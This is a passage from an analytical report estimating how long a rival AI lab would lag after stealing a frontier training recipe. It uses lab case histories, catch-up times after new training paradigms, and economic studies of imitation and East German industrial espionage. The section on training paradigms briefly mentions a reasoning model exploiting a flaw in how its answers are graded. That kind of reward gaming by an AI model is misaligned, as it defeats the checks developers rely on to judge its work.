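Meta also says its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's capability with over ten times less compute. This gives a rough estimate of how outdated the old methods were, assuming the new ones were as good as the leaders' in April 2026. If methods across the industry improve tenfold a year, a tenfold gain is 12 months of progress. Maverick was 12 months old, so its pretraining would have been up to date at release, and its problems must have come from elsewhere, such as later training. If methods improve only threefold a year, the gain is 25 months of progress, and Maverick's pretraining would have been 13 months out of date at release.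 Both estimates are minimums because Meta said "over" ten times.

The second answer would mean that a company with chips, money and experience with large training runs had fallen more than a year behind in pretraining methods. Skill with last year's methods evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will keep up with new ones, but someone who stole a current recipe would already have them.

### Companies with experienced people and fewer chips

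Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it acquired most of its chips later. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which took about as much computing to train as GPT-4. At the end of that year, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s and OpenAI had about 384,000. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, about 42% as much as OpenAI.

By July 2026, Musk considered Anthropic the leader, though less than a year earlier he had said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that the company was having difficulties with compute because demand had grown far faster than planned. The lease on Colossus 1 was due to give it over 220,000 more chips within a month. Despite its money, xAI had not assembled an equally successful team in three years. This is the best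 evidence in these cases that people are harder to obtain than chips, though Anthropic may also have chosen better products and kept more of its staff.

Other companies with experienced founders have not done as well as Anthropic, so it should not be taken as typical. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. It released its first general model, Inkling, a year later, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today". The model scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score for an American open-weight model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026).

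Inkling was also a fairly small run. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 41 billion active parameters × 45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about a fortieth of Grok 3's total. Inkling tied with Claude Opus 4.6, then about five months old, on a leaderboard where people compare web apps made by different models. The test is narrow, but a five-month lag from a run that small does not suggest the team lacked skill.

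The company has also lost much of its founding team. In January 2026, two co-founders and another founding researcher returned to OpenAI together. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, suggest reasons including higher pay elsewhere, limited access to chips and earlier frustration over the company's plans. Each could have delayed Inkling even if everyone involved knew exactly how to train it.

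Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in late 2024 and had released no model by January 2026. But Sutskever had said the company might not release a product until it made a fundamental breakthrough in safety. The lack of a release is at least partly due to that strategy, so this case can't be used to estimate how many months a lack of unwritten training skill delays a rival.

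### Researchers who change employers

Researchers take their skill with them when they change labs, and they move so often that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". In mid-2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which Apple is suing for allegedly using internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective recruits.

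A recruit can pass on skill as the laser builders did, by watching a colleague's run go wrong and recognising the fault. A rival without recruits would therefore lag longer than xAI and Meta did, but there is little evidence on how much longer. Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot made competitive models without competing for the same pool of people, which suggests that American recruits are not essential. But distillation may have helped them do so.

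Hiring individuals also doesn't reproduce the team they came from. xAI's founders came from the best labs, yet the company still had very low utilisation. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios observes that research depends on institutional knowledge and on teams that work together for a long time. Liang similarly argues that DeepSeek's real advantage is its team's accumulated know-how. If so, a rival that hires one person from each of ten teams will probably gain less than one that hires ten people who already work together.

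Staff turnover, reorganisations and bad strategy lengthened these companies' lags for reasons unrelated to how long it takes to learn to train a model. Recruits cause the opposite error, and nobody knows which error is larger, so the lags are neither upper nor lower limits on the delay that a thief would face.

### The range of months

The compute figures below are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

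| Company and starting date | Compute | Experienced staff | First model near the frontier | Time taken | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, founded March or July 2023 | 100,000 in September 2024; 615,000 at end of 2025 | Founders from DeepMind and OpenAI, most gone by March 2026 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 to 23 months | Grok 4.8 weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |
| Meta, restarted June 2025 | About 1 million at end of 2025 | Existing teams and expensive recruits | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
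| Anthropic, founded 2021 | 209,000 at end of 2024; 1.19 million at end of 2025 | Founders from OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | About 3 years | The leader, in Musk's opinion, July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines, funded July 2025 | Total unknown; Inkling's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations | Founders from OpenAI, several since departed | None by July 2026 | More than 12 months | Inkling, the best American open-weight model in July 2026 |
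| Safe Superintelligence, funded late 2024 | Unknown | Founder from OpenAI | None by January 2026 | More than a year | No model by January 2026 |

Meta took 10 months to get near the frontier, and xAI took 19 to 23 months. These times cover whole projects without a stolen recipe, so they are closer to the time needed to rediscover a recipe than to the delay caused by lacking unwritten skill. Most of xAI's time also passed before it had its large cluster.

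Subtracting the time any team would have needed gives a rough range for the delay due to missing skill. For Meta, that range is zero to seven of the ten months, if the at least one training run it must have done took three months. The upper figure assumes that an experienced team would have needed only the time for that run, and the lower figure assumes that it would also have needed ten months to rebuild everything. For xAI, subtracting a three-month run from the six months after Colossus came online leaves at most about three months, although the company may have lost other time while waiting for the chips.

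These cases therefore suggest that lacking unwritten skill delays a rival by zero to about seven months if it can hire from the leaders. A rival that can't hire from them might take longer. Seven months could still be too high for a rival that steals a training recipe, because Meta spent part of that time choosing methods that a stolen recipe would have supplied.

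## Whether each new training paradigm restores the delay

A training paradigm is a broad approach to making a model more capable, such as pretraining on text or reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Much of the skill that a rival lacks is specific to one paradigm. Someone who has spent years diagnosing loss spikes in pretraining may not notice that a reasoning model is exploiting a flaw in how its answers are graded. Even an experienced rival could therefore face a long delay if it steals a recipe that uses a new paradigm.

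The delay might shrink steadily as tools and write-ups spread and experience with each method carries over to the next. If so, rivals should catch up faster each time, whatever the method. Alternatively, each new paradigm might restore the delay, because at first only a few people at one or two labs know how to make it work. The delay would then shrink as those people publish, change jobs or train others, so rivals should be slow to match the first result of a new method and quicker to match later ones.

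### Catch-up times since GPT-4

For each major change, the table below gives the time until a Chinese company first matched the result, measured both from the leader's first known internal success and from public disclosure. It uses Chinese matches because they are the best dated. Chinese companies had fewer chips than the leaders and no stolen recipe, so these times include much more than the tacit delay.

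| Change | Leader's first known success | Public disclosure | First Chinese match | Time from internal success | Time from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a much larger pretraining run | Pretraining finished about August 2022 | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 21 months | 14 months |
| o1, the first reasoning model | Internal project by November 2023 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | At least 14 months | About 4 months |
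| o3, a stronger reasoning model | By December 2024 | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 | None by December 2025 | About 12 months or more | About 12 months or more (8 from release) |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on one coding ranking | Unknown | Just under 7 months |
| Mythos Preview, one of the largest 2026 models | In staff use by February 2026 | April 2026 | Forecast for December 2026 to March 2027 | 10 to 12.4 months | 8.6 to 11 months |
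| OpenAI's faster pretraining gains | February 2026 | November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A shortage of chips probably explains much of the 14-month delay that Epoch AI measured for GPT-4, since GPT-4 was a larger version of a familiar kind of model. Rivals could also match GPT-4's capabilities without learning to train a model of that size. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with more parameters than the original GPT-4, which had a reported 1.8 trillion. It appeared 40 months after GPT-4, and by then much smaller models had long since passed GPT-4 on benchmarks.

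Reasoning is the clearest case of a new paradigm. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. Shlegeris notes that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* by November 2023. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, catching up on at least some benchmarks about four months after o1's release and at least 14 months after OpenAI began the work. DeepSeek may have started on reasoning before it saw o1, in which case its project took longer than four months.

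Rivals took longer to catch up with o3 than with o1. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April, and by December 2025 no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch's index. The reset hypothesis predicts that rivals would catch up faster with o3, because it used the same broad method as o1 and they had already had some practice. Perhaps rivals can easily copy a first demonstration but must run the method at a much larger scale to match the later gains.

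Anthropic's progress also suggests that copying a method is quicker than getting its full benefit. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both jumps and reached Anthropic later.

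How long Anthropic took to catch up with OpenAI on reasoning depends on what counts as catching up. According to the rumour mentioned earlier, it had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within two weeks. It released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five months after o1. Its faster progress began 14 months after o1, if Claude Opus 4.5 marks the start. A thief trying to match the product of a mature recipe would face a task more like the one that took Anthropic 14 months, although the recipe would supply many of the settings and training tasks that Anthropic had to work out.

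Many people instead credit Anthropic's jump to AI coding agents helping its researchers. nostalgebraist objects that nobody offered this explanation for OpenAI's similar jump in 2024, when agents weren't good enough to cause it. But two jumps of similar size can have different causes. Anthropic may also have chosen to use its chips for other work first.

Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and scaling01 treats it as the start of the agent paradigm, but calls this second change in trend more arguable than the first. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked an inflection point, after which models could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, far too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. The two companies must have been developing similar methods in parallel, so a short lag doesn't always mean that an experienced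 lab copied quickly.

Whether Chinese agents have caught up with US ones depends heavily on the test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026, ChinaTechNews.com reports, and AISI found it level with Opus 4.5 on long simulated cyberattacks. Both results give a catch-up time of just under seven months. But in the same month, 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026, in Chinese) judged that Chinese agents were one to two years from parity on complex, long-running programming. It gave more weight to developers' reports from real use than to benchmarks.

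No rival has matched Mythos Preview yet, though one is forecast to. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos Preview has ten trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, and expects other American labs to release models of the same size. If a rival needs a model that large to catch up, it will have to solve scaling problems that Chinese labs have so far been able to avoid.

The delay counted from disclosure was much shorter for o1 than for GPT-4, then lengthened again. The delay counted from internal success appears to have shortened each time, from 21 months to 14, 12 and then 10 to 12. The same cases can therefore seem to support either hypothesis. The apparent decline is weak evidence because two of the four figures are minimums, one is a forecast, and they start from different events: the end of pretraining for GPT-4, the existence of a project for o1, and staff access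 for Mythos Preview. If the Mythos figure also started at the end of pretraining, it would be longer.

### Why disclosure helps rivals

OpenAI worked on reasoning for at least ten months during which no other company released a reasoning model. Within months of o1's release, several had done so, some with several times less computing. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: once one lab has shown that something is possible, others realise they can do it too and put far more effort into it. OpenAI apparently didn't expect this. Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

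Disclosure removes doubt, so a manager who would not have risked thousands of chips on an uncertain idea will risk them on a proven one. Doubt also held back the Western physicists who disbelieved Moscow's sapphire measurements, and DeepMind before it saw GPT-3. Disclosure also narrows the search, because a lab that knows longer reasoning improves answers can drop some of its other ideas and concentrate on that one. If the leader releases the model as well, rivals can compare their own attempts with it and train on its outputs. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading because followers can see from frontier models which direction to take.

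A thief with the recipe already knows that the method works and which method it is, which is most of what disclosure reveals. Disclosure should therefore greatly shorten the time a rival needs to rediscover the method, but shorten the delay from missing tacit skill much less. The time a rival takes to catch up after disclosure is a better guide to the delay after a theft than the time since the developer's internal success, because a rival that has seen the disclosure, like a thief, starts out knowing that the goal is reachable. If DeepSeek began its reasoning work only when it saw o1, inexperience cannot have delayed it by more than about four months.

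However, publishing a new method indirectly shortens the delay caused by unwritten skill. Engineers at many companies start practising the method, and a year later a rival can hire some of them. Others publish their mistakes. If the method stays secret, only one lab has people with experience of using it.

### When leaders stop disclosing

Shlegeris expects a company to become more opaque if it pulls well ahead, perhaps because its own AI is speeding up its research. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell finished products such as coding tools and research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access would.

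Less disclosure would lengthen both rediscovery time and absorption time, but probably not equally. It can therefore make a recipe much more worthwhile to steal, even though it also makes the recipe harder to use. Suppose a rival without the recipe would need 10 months to match a disclosed method, and a thief would need seven. If the leader discloses nothing, the rival without the recipe might need 20 months, and the thief might need nine because it could no longer hire people who have used the method elsewhere. In this invented example, the tacit delay grows by two months, while the time saved by stealing grows from three months to 11.

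A company is unlikely to stay completely silent about a new model. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model, despite not releasing it to the public. Rivals could learn from those results what was possible. A California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Information also spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs.

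OpenAI disclosed more in November 2026, when it published the pretraining losses of its models. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on shared limits, and acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The post didn't explain how OpenAI had achieved its gains, but it showed every other lab that large gains in pretraining were still available. If Ho is right about the four-minute mile, some of those labs will now put more effort into pretraining, and their losses should fall faster in 2027.

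### Tools, published recipes and AI agents

Older skills have become easier to acquire as developers share training software and detailed recipes, including for reinforcement learning, and automate the search for hardware faults. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people can pretrain a model like Llama 3. If so, most of the delay from unwritten skill has gone for models of that generation.

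AI agents could speed up this erosion by doing some of the training work themselves. scaling01 places Kimi K3 at the frontier, alongside Anthropic's Fable 5, on KernelBench, which tests how well a model can write fast low-level code for AI chips. Writing that code used to require scarce specialists, but anyone can download Kimi K3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) find that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

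Agents available to both teams can shorten or lengthen the tacit delay, which is the difference between the times the two teams need to use a recipe. In the invented timeline from the first section, the experienced team needed six months and the rival needed ten. Suppose each total includes a three-month training run whose length depends only on the chips, and agents halve the time for everything else. The experienced team then needs 4.5 months and the rival 6.5, so the delay falls from four months to two. But if only the experienced team knows how to direct the agents and check their work, the rival still needs ten months and the delay rises to 5.5.

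Agents also learn mostly from what people have published, so they should be good at the pretraining methods labs used a few years ago and worse at a method that a single lab has used for six months. They can run experiments to fill the gap, but small experiments can mislead because, as Davidson points out, many methods help only in large runs. On this argument, agents would make the delay shrink faster within each paradigm, but it would still return with the next one.

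### New environments and new ways to fail

Reinforcement learning shows why a new paradigm can restore the delay. A lab that was expert at pretraining in 2023 knew how to keep its chips busy and what a healthy loss curve looked like, but that experience was little help in building and grading thousands of tasks for agents.

The gains also depend on which tasks a lab has built. Epoch found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers may not have concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. A rival that learns to train a model in one field may therefore have to build new tasks for each additional field and find the faults in them. Stealing a complete recipe would give the rival many of those tasks, but not the ability to build new ones.

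虎嗅网 attributes the Chinese lag in long coding tasks to a similar cause. It says Chinese models do well on short tasks but lose track of information or get stuck when they have to edit many files, use several tools in a loop or work for hours. It argues that American companies are ahead partly because they can train on real work done in their own products, with feedback from users around the world. That advantage includes both the data and the knowledge of how to use it, so 虎嗅网's estimate of one to two years to reach parity does not isolate the delay caused by missing skill.

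### The 2026 pretraining gains

OpenAI's pretraining record may be evidence that the delay has reset again, this time in the oldest paradigm. Pachocki gave the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the newest models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

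Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and large gains began with GPT-5.3. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A rival that concentrated on reinforcement learning in those years might have neglected pretraining, and would then have to rebuild that skill to use a 2026 recipe.

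If OpenAI found new methods in early 2026, a thief would have no one outside OpenAI to learn them from, as the reset hypothesis predicts. But gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, in much the same way. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months later, which is enough time for one or two more large training runs on chips that had become available in the meantime.

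gw's account has mixed implications for the delay. Stored-up research consists largely of written results, so a thief could copy much of it, and the recipe would save a lot of time without requiring an entirely new kind of skill. On the other hand, if one of the most experienced teams in the world could not scale up a familiar method for two years, experience from smaller runs is less useful than it seems. A large enough increase in scale might then restore the delay even without a new paradigm.

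The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the losses may not be fully corrected for this. There was also little held-out text. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement, but doubts that it does.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish). A model with a much better pretraining loss could score only slightly higher on tests where an older model can compensate by reasoning at length. If METR is right, a rival could stay close on benchmarks while falling well behind in pretraining,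 and the published lags would not reflect the new delay.

No one outside the labs can yet tell when a rival matched these gains. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses 12 days after OpenAI's, but the two companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so the figures aren't comparable. Anthropic may be behind OpenAI in pretraining, or may have made the same improvements first.

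### The average delay if it resets

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the frequency of new training paradigms matters. Suppose that unwritten skill delays a rival by 12 months when a paradigm first appears, and that this delay halves every six months until another paradigm restores it to 12.

delay after t months = 12 × 2^(−t ÷ 6)

If a new paradigm arrives every T months, the average over the whole cycle is:

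average delay = 72 × (1 − 2^(−T ÷ 6)) ÷ (T × ln 2)

| Months between paradigms | Delay just before the next one | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 8.7 months |
| 12 | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 24 | 3 weeks | 4.1 months |
| 48 | Almost none | 2.2 months |

The average delay rises by more than half if new paradigms arrive every 12 months instead of every 24. Doubling the halving time would have the same effect, because the average depends only on the number of halvings between paradigms. The steady erosion hypothesis corresponds to continuing the last row of the table indefinitely, with the average approaching zero.

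o1 came out 18 months after GPT-4, and Opus 4.5 came out 14 months after o1. The model gives an average delay of 5.0 months for an 18-month interval and 5.9 months for a 14-month interval. But if nostalgebraist is right that agents were a late result of the reasoning paradigm, the delay did not reset in 2025 and the true interval is longer. Future intervals might also be shorter. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that AI would contribute to those discoveries.

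The starting value matters even more, because the average delay is proportional to it. DeepSeek's four-month delay suggests that a starting value of 12 months is too high for the first reasoning models. With a starting value of four months, the average delay would be only 1.4 months if new paradigms arrived every 24 months, and 2.2 months if they arrived every 12. Anthropic's 14-month delay might justify a much higher starting value, but only if missing skill was the main reason for it.

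The average also understates the delay for many thefts, because it assumes that the recipe is stolen at a random time. A thief who wants the newest method will steal it soon after a paradigm appears, when the delay is near its maximum. The model slightly overstates that thief's delay, because it treats the delay as fixed on the day of the theft. By its numbers, someone who stole the recipe on the first day and waited three months before starting would finish about two weeks sooner than someone who started at once. In practice, a rival would start immediately and learn from others' progress while working.

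The catch-up times in the first table cannot determine these inputs. The table covers only six cases, two of them have no datable match yet, and every rival differed from the leader in more than experience. Telling whether the delay resets with each new paradigm or steadily shrinks would require knowing when several similarly equipped labs each mastered the same new method, and labs rarely publish those dates.

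## What copying costs in ordinary industry

AI labs rarely publish the dates that would show how long copying takes, but economists have studied copying in other industries since the 1970s. In a sample of 48 American products, imitators took on average about 70% as long as the innovator. Records from East Germany show that stolen industrial information helped most in sectors already close to the Western level. These ratios and patterns are a useful check on estimates for AI, but the absolute times are less useful because an AI method can go out of date before an ordinary company finishes building a factory.

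### When the owner helps

A company that opens a factory abroad has every reason to share its know-how with the new staff, but the transfer still costs money. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, the economist David Teece (1977) added up the value of the resources that firms needed to get a given manufacturing technology working in another country, and used the total as a measure of how hard the know-how was to move.

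A thief would have to pay for the same learning without help from the owner's engineers, so it should pay more. But Teece measured cost, which doesn't convert directly into delay. Two specialists who spend six months sorting out a new plant add little to a large project's budget but might delay its opening by months, while a much more expensive team working alongside the builders might not delay it at all.

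In a later article, *The Market for Know-How and the Efficient International Transfer of Technology*, Teece examined how the cost of a transfer depends on how much of the technology is codified. He also argued that know-how is hard to sell to an independent company under contract, and that multinational firms avoid many of the difficulties by transferring it within the company. If that holds for AI, a rival that lacks tacit skill will find it easier to hire people who have it, or buy the company they work for, than to pay a competitor to teach it.

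### Imitation without help

Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation, which he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981. They collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products, chosen more or less at random. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitating them would take. The study covered only legal imitation.

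For both innovators and imitators, development time ran from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale. Costs included research, prototypes, factories and equipment, and preparations for manufacturing and marketing. On average, imitators took about 70% as long as innovators and spent about 65% as much.

Individual products varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100%. If AI followed the same pattern, an imitator would need seven months on average to copy a method that took the leader ten, and about half of imitators would need between four and ten months.

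These times exclude any delay before the imitator began work, so they can be shorter than the full lag. Meta's copy of GPT-3 came out 23 months after OpenAI's paper, but Mansfield's method would have counted little more than the 78 days Meta spent on the project. Reasoning models are a better comparison. OpenAI had worked on them for at least ten months when it released o1, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. If DeepSeek started when it saw o1, it took at most 40% of OpenAI's time, which is quick but not unusual in Mansfield's sample. If it started earlier, the percentage was higher.

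Mansfield's imitators could buy the finished product but did not have the innovator's files, so their times are closest to rediscovery time. A thief with the recipe should usually be faster. For two of the unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because they would have had to disclose essential information they were keeping secret. In at least those two cases, imitators took longer partly because they lacked information the innovator could have written down.

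For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator was technically ahead of its rivals, often because of know-how from long experience with related products. Patents did not disclose this know-how, and rivals couldn't easily get it elsewhere, at least for a while. This is the study's clearest evidence of tacit skill slowing imitators. Such know-how can apparently eliminate the cost advantage of imitating, but it did so for no more than about seven of the 48 products. It may have slowed other imitators by smaller amounts that can't be seen in the averages.

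Mansfield also studied how quickly information reaches competitors, using data from 100 American firms. The study, published in 1985, found that rivals generally knew about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures measure how long information stays secret, and they are about twice the six months that Cottier estimated for GPT-3 and that DeepMind chose for its embargoes.

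After learning how something works, companies still need time to put it to use. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured this later stage by how long companies took to cite one another's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Some of that time went on writing and publication, so the gap between the one year companies took to learn how something worked and the three to five years they took to cite it overstates how long they needed to absorb it.

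### What East Germany gained from spying

The Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. Its database of their scientific and technical reports survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how much the stolen information was worth. A longer 2017 version of the paper explains the method.

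1. Stasi staff had labelled each report with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common and matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. This placed 151,627 reports in at least one sector.
2. They estimated each sector's total factor productivity in both countries. This is the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of machinery don't explain.
3. They compared the reports a sector received over three years with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for patent applications, as a stand-in for each country's own research, and for the size of the gap at the start.

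The economists used three-year periods because they assumed a stolen document was unlikely to raise measured productivity within a year. With one-year periods, the estimated effect was about a third smaller. This is consistent with factories needing more than a year to get the full benefit, but it does not measure how long they took to absorb the stolen information.

Spying and productivity might also have risen together for some other reason, for instance if the Stasi sent informants to sectors where it already expected East Germany to catch up. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only variation from informants who were in place by 1970, and then using the departures of productive informants. Both methods gave larger effects than the original analysis.

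The 2020 paper concludes that, without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15%. The 2017 version put the gain at about 6%, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. East German productivity was growing by about 1.5% a year in the average sector, so two decades of spying added the equivalent of roughly four to nine years of growth. West German productivity was still nearly three times as high in 1989, according to the 2017 figures.

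The gains depended heavily on how far behind a sector was. In the 2017 analysis, a given amount of information had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases closest to the West German level as in the third quarter. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in more advanced sectors were better able to use the information. A well-resourced AI rival only months behind would probably resemble those sectors.

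Computers and electronics were an exception to the overall narrowing. The sector received far more reports than any other, yet West Germany's productivity lead grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Without the spying, it would have reached 562%. The stolen information slowed but didn't reverse East Germany's decline in a field where the West was moving quickly. Some of it arrived late. The manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents on a new memory chip in November 1986, and the earliest delivery that Glitz and Meyersson mention came in May 1988.

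A small number of reports produced most of the benefit. Of the reports it graded, the Stasi rated fewer than 3% "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. This fits Amodei's description of AI secrets that are only a few lines long but worth a fortune. The grades are an imperfect guide, though, because reports rated low in value also seemed to help more than average ones.

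East Germany's own research appears to have suffered. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information reduced a sector's later patent applications by about half the East German average. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson's conclusion that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader". Patents may overstate the damage, because a factory could hardly apply to patent a Western process it had copied. But if the research did shrink, the country also lost some of its ability to use what it stole. Mansfield observed that firms and nations that spend heavily on research tend to adopt other people's inventions quickly.

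In *Out of Sight*, the historian Jonathan Zatlin uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to challenge the Stasi's reputation for operational success and economic usefulness. He argues that the Stasi undermined its own intelligence gathering by separating observation from interpretation. If he is right, a better organised thief could have got more from the same documents.

### How well the results apply to AI

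Mansfield's products were mostly physical, so both the innovator and the imitator had to build a factory. Work that both sides have to do pushes the ratio of their times towards 100%. Suppose an innovator took 40 months and an imitator took 28, or 70% as long, and each spent 12 of those months on a factory. Without the factory, the times would be 28 months and 16, and the imitator would take 57% as long. A rival that already has a data centre might therefore beat Mansfield's average.

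But a training run is also work that both sides have to do. If a leader's ten-month project included a three-month run, an imitator might need the same three months for the run but only four months instead of seven for everything else, for a total of seven months, or again 70% of the leader's time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the ratio found in factories could also hold for software. The cost figure is less likely to hold, because it includes marketing and because a rival that already owns its chips would count its spending differently.

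AI researchers change jobs often, which should spread know-how faster than in the industries Mansfield studied. Know-how can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies that melted scrap in small mills. At ten of them, engineers routinely traded proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes direct competitors. He had included the eleventh because others in the industry told him it didn't trade. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

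These engineers expected useful information in return for their help, and they kept back anything they thought was vital to their own company. One firm kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting. An AI company whose researchers have friends at the leading labs could probably learn missing skills in much the same way. A rival that researchers at those labs distrust, or one that has to hide that it stole a recipe, could not ask for help so freely. The tacit delay may therefore differ a good deal between two rivals with equally good engineers and the same number of chips.

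AI changes so quickly that the absolute times in the older studies are unreliable for it. Mansfield found that rivals took about a year to learn how a new process worked. If AI methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, a year-old method needs ten times as much computing as the newest one to get the same result. East German electronics is a better guide than the average East German sector, because the technology it was copying was also improving quickly, and a lot of stolen information was not enough to close the gap.

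The finding about distance from the frontier should apply to AI, because it depends on whether engineers can use new information, not on whether the product is physical. Mansfield's finding that experience with related products can occasionally make copying as costly as inventing should apply too. It is less certain that theft would reduce an AI company's own research as much as it seems to have done in East Germany, which had a planned economy and faced a Western trade embargo. A company competing for customers would have stronger reasons to continue its own research.

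Mansfield's ratios give a rough test for an estimate of absorption time. If a method took the leader ten months, an average imitator would need seven, and a thief should typically need less. An estimate above ten months needs a specific justification, such as a shortage of chips or a method unlike anything the rival has tried. The tacit delay is the absorption time minus the time an experienced team would need. If that team needed four months, the tacit delay would be three months for a seven-month absorption time and six months for a ten-month one. These limits are approximate, because some of Mansfield's imitators probably had more experience with similar products than an AI rival would have with the leader's newest methods.

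## Nuclear weapons: how much transferred information saved

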